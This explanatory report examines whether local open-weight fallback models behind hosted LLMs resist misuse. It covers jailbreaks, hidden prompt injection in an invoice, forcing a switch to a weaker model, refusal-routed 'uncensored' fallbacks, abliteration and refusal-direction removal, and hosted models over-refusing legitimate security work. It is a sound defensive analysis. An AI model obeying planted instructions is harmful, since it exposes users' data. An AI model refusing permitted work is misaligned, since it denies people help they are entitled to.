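# Local fallback language models: can their resistance to misuse be assumed?

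## What a local fallback model is and what is assumed about it

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. Many applications that depend on one, such as customer-service chats, coding tools and assistants that sort mail, send each request over the internet to a hosted model, which its developer or a cloud provider runs in a data centre. When the provider has an outage, these applications get no reply. One remedy is to keep a second model in reserve on a local machine.

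An application's primary model is the one it tries first, and a fallback model is one that answers when the primary fails, is unavailable or declines. A local model runs on hardware that the user or the operator controls. The operator is the person or organisation that builds and runs the application and chooses its models. Local fallbacks are typically open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Operators add them to keep a service running, but then also have to consider whether the replacement will decline harmful requests and resist manipulation well enough for the work it takes over.

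### How a request reaches the fallback

A fallback chain is an ordered list of models with a rule for when to move to the next one. The application sends its request to the first model. If that request fails, for example by returning an error code or getting no reply within a time limit, the routing software usually tries to recover before it changes models. OpenClaw, an agent program that answers people through chat apps and can run commands and edit files for them, makes up to ten attempts when a provider reports too many requests. It then tries any other login it has for that provider and, according to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, moves to the next model only after that.

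Hermes Agent, a similar program from the company Nous Research, switches models by opening a connection to the fallback, swapping in the new model's name and address, and continuing the conversation. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes the switch as "seamless" because the history, context and earlier tool calls (a model's requests that the program do something, such as open a file) carry over. In both programs the switch normally lasts for one turn, and the user's next message goes to the primary again. During an intermittent outage, a single conversation can therefore contain replies from two models, each working from text that the other wrote.

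A local model can stand in for a hosted one because programs that serve local models commonly accept requests in the format of OpenAI's hosted service. The application sends the same message and reads the same kind of reply whichever model answers. Igris' *Local LLM Fallback*, a small vendor's documentation for software of this type, gives an example in which the request names "gpt-4" as its model. If no cloud provider responds within five seconds, a model on the device answers instead, with no change to the application's code.

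OpenClaw's *Local models* describes a hybrid configuration whose primary model is Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first fallback is a model served by LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, and the second is Claude Opus 4.6, another hosted Anthropic model. So when Sonnet fails, the request goes to the local model before Opus. The configuration lists the local model as "my-local-model", a placeholder that the operator replaces with the name of the model they have loaded. Operators who want no fallback can set an empty list.

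Nothing in the text of an answer identifies the model that wrote it. The routing software usually keeps a record, but often where only a programmer would look. LiteLLM, a gateway that organisations run between their applications and various models, puts an identifier in a response header. According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, its spending log also records the name of the model group originally requested and the number of fallback attempts. OpenClaw posts a notice that names the fallback, the selected model and the reason, but it does so only once per change and not in group or channel conversations. People in a shared channel can therefore read a local model's replies throughout an outage with no visible sign that the model has changed, unless somebody asks the program for its status.

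### What sets off the switch

Systems usually switch to a fallback model because of an outage, a timeout or a rate limit (a provider's cap on requests in a given period). Hermes Agent retries after a rate limit or a server error and falls back if the retries fail, but it switches at once if the login is rejected or the model is missing. OpenClaw also switches when an account runs out of credit, and with LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* the gateway switches models when spending on one exceeds the limit set for an access key. Some systems also switch when a request is too long for the primary model.

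Systems differ most in what they do when the primary model refuses a request. OpenClaw usually ends the turn and shows the user the refusal. In the exceptions, the request stays with the same provider. OpenClaw retries certain OpenAI cybersecurity refusals once on another OpenAI model, and some Anthropic refusals go through Anthropic's own fallback feature. Hermes Agent also shows refusals to the user. LiteLLM has a separate fallback setting for requests that a provider rejects under its content policy, and the operator can choose any model in the configuration, including a local one. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, tries the next model on the list by default when moderation blocks a request. The sample code in OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists MythoMax-L2-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, directly after Claude Sonnet.

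Anthropic's version is more restrictive. Several current Claude models come with safety classifiers, separate checks that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the service can retry a declined request on another Claude model, either one that Anthropic recommends for that category of request or one from a permitted list. The response includes the name of the model that answered and marks the handover. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and category according to that model's capability, so someone has at least considered how the second model should handle the request. An operator who sends refused requests to a local model has no assurance that anyone has done this. The operator also has to set up the chain to detect refusals, because Claude returns them as successful responses, and a chain that checks only for error codes will pass them to the user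 as answers.

### Hybrid products from Google and Apple

The official products for combining cloud and on-device models work in much the same way but fall back in fewer situations. Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* includes a mode called PREFER_IN_CLOUD, in which the app uses the hosted model when the device is online and the on-device model when it is offline. Any other failure produces an error for the app to handle. The same rule applies in Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Apple apps*, where the hosted model is Google's Gemini and the fallback is Apple's own on-device model. Because those two models come from different developers, they can't be assumed to have had similar training.

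Apple also offers developers a larger model on its servers, through a service named Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Adding server side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* recommends retrying on the on-device model if the network is unavailable. When a user has used up the day's allowance, however, Apple (2026) recommends in a developer session that the app show a persistent notice with a button for raising the limit.

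So a rate limit or server fault would trigger the local model under OpenClaw, but not under Google's cloud-first mode. Google's two libraries also return a property with each response identifying where the answer came from, although the app's developer has to display it. The platform supplies the on-device model, so an Android developer can choose between a stable and a preview category but does not search the internet for a model file.

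### An email assistant, and some terms

A small firm might use an email assistant that can read incoming mail, search the firm's files and send replies. The primary is a large hosted model, and the fallback is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on an office computer. That size is realistic, since Igris lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 as a 4.7-gigabyte file. The file uses under five bits per parameter; at 16 bits, the model would need about 16 gigabytes. Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantization. If the hosted model's provider has an outage, the local model takes over the mailbox, the file search and the ability to send.

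Suppose an employee asks the assistant to write an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines such a request. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, the employee might present the fake email as a scene in a novel or as material for a staff exercise. Whether the request is direct or disguised, the person typing is the one who wants the harmful result.

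In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to redirect the model. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line in white text telling the assistant to forward the last month's correspondence to an outside address. The employee who asked for a summary of the invoice has done nothing wrong and may never see the line. An earlier version of the OpenClaw documentation warned that small or heavily quantized models raise this risk.

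*Over-refusal* occurs when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It is the opposite fault from complying with a harmful request. For example, an assistant might refuse to summarise a bank's genuine warning about password theft. Hosted services over-refuse too, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its classifier for cyber harm.

*Security alignment* means how well a model's trained behaviour resists misuse and manipulation, apart from any filters around it. According to OpenClaw, local models do not provide the safety filters of hosted providers, so any resistance the 8-billion-parameter fallback has must come from its training, unless the firm adds other safeguards.

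### The presumption of adequacy

An operator who installs the fallback, sees that it answers and goes no further is relying on an argument, whether or not anyone has written it down. Put as strongly as possible, it has six premises:

1. The fallback meets the application's ordinary requests.
2. Its developer trained it to resist misuse.
3. That training, and not the hosted service around a model, is what protects an application.
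4. Compression leaves the effects of the training intact.
5. The installed file and settings are those that the developer tested.
6. A model that refuses harmful requests also resists hidden instructions.

If all six hold, the operator may presume that the fallback resists misuse and manipulation well enough for the application, without testing that resistance. The argument is much harder to dismiss because it does not require the fallback to be as resistant as the primary.

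The premise about ordinary requests is the one operators are most encouraged to check. OpenClaw warns that a model which answers a short prompt may still fail at a full agent task, and recommends trying real tasks before making it the default. Apple urges developers to use evaluations to choose between its server model, which accepts 32,768 tokens (word fragments), and its on-device model, which accepts 8,192 on newer devices. These checks mostly test whether the model can do the work. A fallback can pass them all by summarising mail and drafting polite replies, without anyone having tested how it responds to a jailbreak. Igris' list of benefits for its local fallback includes uptime, use without a network, cost and speed, but not security.

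The next three premises are plausible for a similar reason: very little in everyday use would show that they were false. Model developers do train for refusal, and an operator may reasonably expect that a well-known developer has done so. A user who receives a refusal from a hosted service often cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it, so crediting the model is natural. A compressed model still writes fluently, which is what people notice.

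How safe it is to assume that the installed file matches the tested one depends heavily on the product. The assumption is reasonably safe when Google's or Apple's platform supplies the on-device model. In the OpenClaw configuration, it depends on what the operator put in place of "my-local-model" and on the settings of the program that serves it.

That leaves hidden instructions. A model that recognises a bad request from its user may miss one in an email, though it seems reasonable to expect it to recognise both. The hidden line in the invoice is an instruction to forward some correspondence, which is an ordinary task for an email assistant. It is harmful because of who is making the request and where the mail would go. A model could have an excellent record of refusing to write password-stealing emails and still forward the correspondence.

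The argument needs all six premises to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. If an operator gave each premise a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all six are true would be about 53%. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are surely not independent. A developer who takes care over refusal training, for example, may well take care over prompt injection too. One false premise would not prove the email assistant's fallback unsafe. The model might still resist attacks well, but the operator would need evidence about the model itself to know that.

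## What counts as adequate, and which requests reach the fallback

Whether a fallback model is adequate depends on the application it serves and on who might attack it. A rough formula makes the dependence visible:

expected harm = N × p × h

Here N is the number of attempts at misuse or manipulation that reach the model, p is the share that succeed, and h is the average damage from a success. The fallback is adequate if the total damage from everyone who might try stays below what the operator will accept. The model's training mainly affects p, which also depends on the attacker's skill. The application largely determines h by what it lets the model read and do. N depends on who can reach the model and what makes the application switch to it.

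An offline summariser on a laptop condenses documents and can only display text. Suppose its model follows half of all hidden instructions. A line planted in a downloaded contract might make it leave out an awkward clause, which could harm an owner who signs without reading, but the program cannot send the contract to anybody. If the same model is the fallback in the firm's email assistant, the line in white text on the invoice can get a month of correspondence forwarded to a stranger, and anyone who knows the firm's address can send as many such invoices as they like. p is the same in both applications, but N and h are much higher in the second, so the model could easily be adequate for the summariser and inadequate for the email assistant.

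### Who is attacking

People who call open-weight models unsafe are often thinking of an adversary who controls the weights (the trained parameters). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who said that companies hosting closed models can put safeguards in place. With an open-weight model, he said, those safeguards are gone, can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless".

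This is about right for a person who holds the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the same point, that a developer may train a model not to hack, but anybody can download it and retrain it to hack. They can also use abliteration, which means editing the parameters to remove a model's tendency to refuse. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a public library of models, returns more than 8,000 models.

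In the email assistant, however, the operator holds the weights and presumably wants the model to refuse. An employee can only type prompts, and the supplier who sends the invoice can only plant text for the model to read. Cappos's claim is good evidence of what the public can do with a released model, but very little evidence of how the firm's unmodified copy will respond to an employee's prompt. The claim would apply to an application that installs its fallback on each customer's laptop, because the customer would then have the weights too.

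The same article describes an attack that needed no change to the weights. Researchers at Mindgard, a security company, interfered with the system instructions of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and convinced it that it was running in a secure test environment. Mindgard said that Kimi then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons, and that the whole process took a week. This attack is much closer to what an operator has to worry about. Any employee could try it if the researchers overrode the instructions by prompting, but not if they edited the instructions directly, because the firm writes those.

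Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, lists two kinds of attack on a messaging assistant: crafted messages sent through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, and instructions hidden in uploaded documents and images. Huang also describes users who build trust over many messages before asking for what they want. This matters for a fallback that inherits the conversation, because its context may include twenty messages that an attacker used to prepare the primary model.

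For the email assistant, planted text is probably the larger worry. An employee who wants a fake bank email can get one from an abliterated model at home, so a compliant fallback adds little to what the employee can already do, though the firm may still not want its own assistant to write such an email. The sender of the invoice can't use another model instead, because only this assistant can open the firm's mailbox.

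### Whether the fallback can do the ordinary work

The presumption of adequacy starts from the premise that the fallback meets the application's ordinary requests. This is often true, and an operator can easily check it. Large open-weight models can do demanding work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. But these models are far too large to run on an ordinary office computer, and their results are weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model.

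The requests that reach a fallback may also be unusual. LiteLLM lets an operator set a separate fallback for requests that exceed the primary's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Such a fallback receives only the longest requests, which a small local model is least likely to handle. Switching models partway through a task can also lose earlier reasoning, because some hosted models return it in an encrypted form that another provider's model cannot decrypt. The gateway drops the encrypted reasoning but keeps any readable summary, and the new model has to reason afresh. A fallback that summarises single emails well could therefore do badly when it takes over a long task that another model planned.

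An operator can find most of these faults by testing the fallback on real tasks, including some interrupted halfway, because they lead to poor work that somebody notices. After this testing, the premise is reasonable for outages. But a more capable fallback is also more useful to anyone who gets it to comply with a harmful request.

### How the trigger changes the risk

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The primary model complies with 5% of the harmful requests and the fallback with 30%. These invented figures show how much the number of harmful answers depends on what triggers the fallback. If the primary is always available, the application gives 50 harmful answers.

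If a random outage sends 1% of all requests to the fallback, it receives 10,000 requests, about 10 of them harmful, and complies with 3 of those. The primary receives the other 990 harmful requests and complies with 49.5 on average, for a total of 52.5. Although the fallback is six times as compliant as the primary, the outage raises the number of harmful answers by only 5%.

If the operator keeps the same two models but instead sends every refused request to the fallback, the primary still complies with 50 harmful requests, and the 950 it refuses go to the local model. The local model complies with 30% of those, or 285, which brings the total to 335.

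That total is higher than the 300 harmful answers the fallback would give if it handled all the traffic alone, because each harmful request now has two chances to succeed. The figure of 335 assumes that the two models' mistakes are independent. If the fallback complied with every harmful request that the primary complied with, the total would be 300, and if it complied with none of those, it would be 350. So the chain is weaker than the fallback alone unless the overlap is complete.

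| What sends requests to the fallback | Harmful requests it receives | Harmful answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the primary is always available | 0 | 50 |
| A random outage affecting 1% of requests | about 10 | about 53 |
| Every refusal by the primary | 950 | about 335 |
| An outage that coincides with every harmful request | 1,000 | 300 |

Some gateways can send a request to the fallback when the primary model refuses it. LiteLLM does this through its content-policy setting, and OpenRouter does it by default. LiteLLM also documents an example under the heading "Fallback to uncensored model if llm refuses to answer", in which a rule passes the request to MythoMax-L2-13B if the primary's reply contains "i don't think i can answer". As written, the rule is case-sensitive, so it would miss a refusal that began with a capital "I". The example is evidently a demonstration, and its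 uncensored model is hosted, but an operator could substitute a local model by changing one name.

Anthropic's server-side retry shows how an operator might limit this kind of fallback. It runs only when a safety classifier declines a request, while an outage or rate limit returns an error to the application. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and under the default setting those refusals stand. The permitted targets are also few. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a request that Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines can go only to Claude Sonnet 5. An operator who builds a similar chain with a local model can easily make it broader by accident. A classifier block and a refusal by the model itself have the same stop reason, as Anthropic notes, so a rule that checks only the stop reason will forward both.

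After a fallback model takes over a conversation, Anthropic's service also sends later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals. In a chain that ends in a weaker local model, the same design would let a user open with a request that the primary model is sure to refuse, then continue the conversation with the fallback.

### An attacker who can cause the switch

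The calculation for the outage assumed that harmful requests arrive at random times, but an attacker has good reason to send them during an outage. If all 1,000 harmful requests arrived while the primary was down, the fallback would comply with 300 of them, almost as many as under the refusal trigger. The attacker might not have to cause the outage, since noticing one and acting quickly could be enough.

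Triggering the fallback may not be difficult either. An attacker could send the firm thousands of long emails until the assistant reached the provider's rate limit, then send the invoice with the hidden line, which the local model would read. An attacker could exploit a spending limit in the same way.

An attacker can also try to reach the fallback without an outage, by padding a request until it is too long for the primary. In LiteLLM, such a request can go to the general fallback even if the operator never set up a fallback for long requests. But this attack will often fail, because the padded request still has to fit the fallback, and a local model often accepts less text than the hosted one.

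People with direct access to a gateway may have had an easier way to reach the weaker model, by adding a field to a request that forced a fallback. From version 1.85.0, LiteLLM removes certain test flags of this kind from incoming requests, which suggests that earlier versions acted on them.

Huang describes OpenClaw's failover as a defence that switches models "when abuse is detected". This seems to conflict with OpenClaw's own documentation, in which a refusal usually ends the turn. In a program that did work as Huang describes, switching would help only if the second model resisted abuse better than the first. If the second model were a small local one, the program would send its most suspicious requests to the model least able to handle them.

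### When the refusal is the mistake

A refusal is often not a success, although this report has counted it as one so far. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the way hosted models' guardrails hinder legitimate security work. When a model declines to analyse a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, possibly during a live attack. Attackers avoid this penalty because models with fewer restrictions are freely available. Talos adds that hosted models' restrictions were once worth accepting because those models reasoned better than open-weight ones, but that most of this gap has closed.

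One of the remedies Talos proposes is the refusal trigger from the calculation above, in which a gateway sends refused prompts to a smaller, unconstrained model that the organisation controls. Talos argues that the organisation should control its own safeguards, not that it should have none.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best evidence for the argument. The company turned to GLM-5.2 only after trying hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Analysing the intrusion meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune, the models "refused a large part of that work". Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the intruder's data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable local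 model "vetted and ready" before an incident, and adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Such cases may be fairly common in security work. Anthropic charges for a refusal before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cyber harm is not one of them. Over-refusal can also go unnoticed. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed.

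Suppose the primary in the invented example also wrongly declines 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990. The refusal trigger then sends 10,940 requests to the fallback, not many more than the random outage did, but 8.7% of them are harmful instead of 0.1%. If the fallback answers all the harmless ones, users get 9,990 more useful answers and 285 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 35 to 1. An operator might gladly accept that if the application's worst answer is embarrassing, but 285 is far too many if the worst answer does serious damage.

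A security team can improve this ratio greatly because its users are a few known analysts with little reason to ask for anything harmful. Nearly every refusal is therefore a mistake, and a compliant fallback has almost no downside. This makes Talos's argument convincing for its intended readers, but it doesn't apply to an assistant open to the public, where some refusals are correct.

Even a security team's fallback should not be "unconstrained", because it reads material written by attackers. An intruder who expects a language model to analyse the log can leave instructions in it, such as to ignore a particular account. Hugging Face reported decoy activity in its log, though not instructions of this kind. Its analysts needed a model that would answer them freely but disregard any instructions in the log. Talos recommends measuring the refusal rate, which would show how often analysts are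 blocked but not whether the replacement can disregard such instructions.

### What would justify a presumption

An operator who presumes that an untested model is adequate needs some reason to think that models of that kind usually are. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, thinks people who host models themselves want reasonable alignment by default. If so, developers who want their models to be popular have an incentive to provide it, which might give the operator such a reason.

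This plausibly describes what most operators want. The small firm surely does not want an assistant that helps with password theft. But demand for resistance to misuse produces it only if buyers can tell which models have it, and ordinary use reveals very little about that. Some self-hosters also want the reverse, as Talos's preference for unconstrained models shows. Open-weight models fared worst in the tests Whitehead reported, so the demand does not yet seem to have had the desired effect.

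Common release standards would be a firmer basis for assuming resistance to misuse, but in 2025 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that none existed and that each developer decided alone. OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss for extra testing and deliberately fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Even OpenAI's test concerned an adversary who changes the weights. A good result would show that a modified copy is not much more dangerous than other available models, but not whether an unmodified copy would obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

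A model's general capability is no substitute for such a standard. In an interview with Latent Space, Kolter and his co-founder Matt Fredrikson argued that frontier models do not automatically become safer as they scale.

Independent measurement could do more. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for instructions hidden in external content. The company also does private evaluations for AI laboratories, but says it pays for the public ones itself, keeps editorial control and publishes the results for others to examine. A good score would be a real reason to expect resistance from the model tested. But the tracker is for frontier models, so its scores can't be assumed to apply to a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on an office computer.

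For the offline summariser, an operator can reasonably do without most of this evidence, since a wrong presumption would do little harm. But the firm with the email assistant would need to know a good deal about how that particular model learned to refuse, and what else it learned to resist, because the firm lets strangers give text to a model that can send mail.

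## How models learn to refuse, and why they differ

The firm with the email assistant assumes that the developer of its fallback model trained it to resist misuse. Most well-known developers do train their chat models to refuse some requests, so that assumption is usually true in a weak sense. But developers differ greatly in how much of this training they do and which requests it targets.

### From predicting text to declining requests

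A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model has no settled tendency to refuse, because predicting text does not involve sorting questions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) needed jailbreaks to get three chat models to answer questions that such models often refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They put these questions to the base versions of the same models directly, without jailbreaks.

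Refusal comes from safety post-training, a later and much smaller stage. In the simplest method, the developer has people or another model write replies to a set of requests, politely refusing harmful ones such as "write an email that impersonates a bank". Training then raises the probability of each token in the reply, given the request and the tokens before it. The developer also has to include harmless requests with helpful replies, or the model may learn to refuse nearly everything.

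Preference training uses comparisons instead. The developer collects two replies to the same request and marks one as better. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It minimises this loss:

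L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ) ]

Here x is the request, y₊ the better reply and y₋ the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x, and π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy from before this stage. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a reply has become during this stage. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. E is the average over all pairs. The constant β sets how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss, and a larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

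At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes a refusal three times as likely and the harmful answer a third as likely, the difference multiplied by a β of 0.1 is about 0.22, σ is about 0.55, and the loss falls to about 0.59.

This formula has no term for harm. It favours a refusal only where somebody has marked the refusal as the better reply. If the pairs mark refusing as worse, the same formula will train a model to summarise a bank's genuine fraud warning. The developer's safety policy is therefore contained in the pairs, and for a kind of request that none of them resembles, the developer can only hope that the training generalises.

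Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can be trained another way. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, a model first answers requests with a written safety policy in its prompt. OpenAI keeps the answers whose reasoning applied the policy well, removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the result, so that the model has to recall the policy instead of reading it. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, in which new answers are scored against the policy.

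*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. The researchers asked for a fake review to damage a business and wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, so that it began by agreeing to help. The model then generated reasoning that its policy disallowed harassment and defamation, and it refused. A model that had learned only to imitate refusals would have had much less basis for refusing after that opening.

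### The developer's choices

A developer first has to choose which harms to cover. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, includes a table of standard categories of harm and what the developers did about each before release. Two outside organisations tested the model's offensive cyber capabilities. The table lists sex-related crimes as only partly evaluated and privacy as "mitigated by design", because the developers filtered personal data out of the training text. An operator can look up the harms that matter to an application and see where the developers did little. Many models have no comparable record. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, reported no results of its own on the safeguards of its GLM-5.2 model, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

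The developer also decides how many disguised requests to include in the training. RealSafe-R1-7B is a version of a small DeepSeek model that had little safety training. Its makers added about 15,000 examples, of which roughly 10,000 were direct harmful requests and 5,000 were jailbreaks. With only the first 10,000, the model might have done just as well on a test of direct requests but been much less likely to refuse an employee who asked for the fake bank email as a scene in a novel.

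Even the grammar of the training examples matters. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms without changing what each asked for. They tried every version ten times on each of 16 chat models and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. In every model, at least one of the other forms succeeded more often than the command. The increase ranged from 15 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 to 71 points for an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, which evidently predates Apertus 1.5.

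These increases look larger than they would with a single attempt, because a request counts as successful if any of ten attempts works. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a Google model, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts but 24 points when the model gave only its most likely answer. That is still a large effect for a change in wording that need not be an attack, since an employee might phrase a bad request as a question just to be polite.

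Klerings and colleagues traced the weakness to the training data. In the public post-training data of three open models, commands heavily outnumber the alternatives. When they made the training data more varied, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 85% to 8% without a loss of general ability. A developer who makes this change can therefore fix most of the weakness, but an operator can't easily tell which developers have made it.

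Stricter refusal can also mean refusing more harmless requests. In the same experiments, the small Gemma 2 refused all 100 harmful commands, but it also refused 25 of 100 harmless commands that sounded harmful. When the requests were put in the grammatical form it complied with most, it answered 24 of the harmful ones and refused only 8 of the harmless ones. A developer who wants a popular general assistant may well accept more harmful answers to avoid annoying users with harmless requests. That choice could be reasonable for the developer's typical user but bad for the firm's mailbox.

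Finally, the developer decides which files to publish. Many developers release both a base model and a chat model, distinguished only by a suffix on the chat model's name, such as "Instruct", "Chat" or "it". An operator who picks the base file gets none of the post-training.

### Refusal inside the network

Post-training can produce reliable refusals and still change rather little inside the model. At each layer, a network represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the space of these activations largely controls refusal. The method is simple. One averages the activations for harmful requests, averages those for harmless requests and takes the difference, r. To remove the direction from an activation a, one subtracts the part of a that lies along it:

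a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In each model they studied, removing the direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Abliteration usually makes the same removal permanent. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal involves several directions, which together form a cone, and not just one. The disagreement is about geometry, and on either account somebody with the weights has a compact target.

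Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the parameters responsible for refusals. In each of two pairs of models with the same architecture, they copied selected parameters from the model with safety training into the one without. These models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Copying the MLP parameters of RealSafe-R1-7B restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying its attention parameters restored 5, 2 and 10.

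Some of that gap may reflect how many parameters they copied. Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the other pair, has roughly four times as many MLP parameters as attention parameters, going by its published dimensions. The finding about depth is harder to explain this way. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and repeatedly added whichever block restored the most refusals. In all six searches, the first block added was layers 8 to 11, out of 28 layers in one pair and 32 in the other. Adding further blocks sometimes reduced refusal, so the blocks' effects are not independent. At least in the RealSafe pair, it is hard to copy refusals of harmful prompts without also copying refusals of harmless ones. With all of RealSafe's MLP parameters, the model refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, compared with none when it had the attention parameters.

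Qi and colleagues (2025) compared chat models with their base versions and found that, on harmful requests, the two differ mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. This is roughly what one would expect from training on example refusals. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, and once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", even a base model is likely to continue with a refusal. Training can therefore meet its objective by changing the opening and leaving the rest of the answer much as it was.

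If so, a model that has begun a harmful answer should be likely to continue it, and Li and colleagues found that this was the case. When they wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves, attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often on average, and the success rate against ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Whether an attacker can control the start of an answer depends on the service around the model.

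Some evidence also suggests that post-training mostly suppresses answers without deleting the knowledge behind them. Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted linear regressions to the activations of base models as they read a bland sentence about, for example, an occupation. The regressions predicted the base model's answers to questions that the chat model refuses. When applied to the chat model's activations, they often predicted its answers once it was jailbroken, though they did poorly for political figures and invented names. The questions concerned dubious social statistics, not dangerous instructions, so the result may not fully carry over to the latter.

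If refusal depends on a small part of the network and the model's general ability does not, as these findings suggest, a change to the parameters can damage refusal and leave the model writing as well as before. Compression and fine-tuning by third parties both change the parameters, and an operator's ordinary checks would miss the damage. The findings also suggest that refusal can be repaired with little training. RealSafe, for example, used 15,000 examples.

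These findings are less useful for predicting what a supplier who sends an invoice or an employee at the keyboard could achieve, since neither can subtract a direction from the model's activations. Those attackers rely on requests that training didn't cover, such as ones with unusual phrasing. The evidence on where models store refusal comes from only two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and most tests used just 30 prompts. A model trained to reason about a policy may not store refusal in the same few layers.

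### A comparison of 32 models

Li and colleagues at Huawei studied which features of a model go with resistance to misuse. They tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They ran every model on their own hardware with its developer's recommended settings, which makes their results unusually relevant to a local fallback. The roughly 22,000 harmful prompts came from five public datasets. Two of the datasets also contain jailbroken versions of their requests, made with 56 techniques in total.

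They also tried two attacks that imitate a reasoning model's thoughts, using text such as "I need to come up with strategies to" do the harmful thing. One attack adds this text to the end of the user's request, and the other puts it at the start of the model's reply. Each had a milder and a stronger version. The study made 4.6 million calls to the models in total. A guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified each response nine times, and the study used the majority result.

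GPT-OSS-20B was the safest, followed by the reasoning version of Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next and then GPT-OSS-120B. The most vulnerable families were Seed-OSS, Mistral's 2023 model, and the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. GPT-OSS-20B was ahead of other models by up to 55% on average. An operator who picks an open-weight model without checking such results could end up with one almost anywhere in that range.

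The ranking needs careful reading, though. Li and colleagues took the highest success rate among the imitation attacks on each dataset, then averaged the rates across the five datasets. The highest rate usually came from the attack on the start of the reply, which an employee typing into the email assistant probably can't carry out. The datasets also count equally, so 920 direct requests in three of them make up three-fifths of a model's score, while nearly 21,000 prompts in the two datasets with jailbreaks make up the rest. The score counts only harmful responses, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

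Averages also hide particular weaknesses. Gemma-3-27B was among the five safest models, but one roleplay jailbreak succeeded against it every time. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was unexpectedly weak against encoded requests, which raised the success rate 4.4 times. Across models, the most effective techniques were roleplay, automated searches for disruptive strings of text, and prompt injection. Li and colleagues use "prompt injection" to mean instructions from the user that tell the model not to refuse, rather than instructions hidden in somebody else's email, so the study provides no direct evidence about the white text on the invoice.

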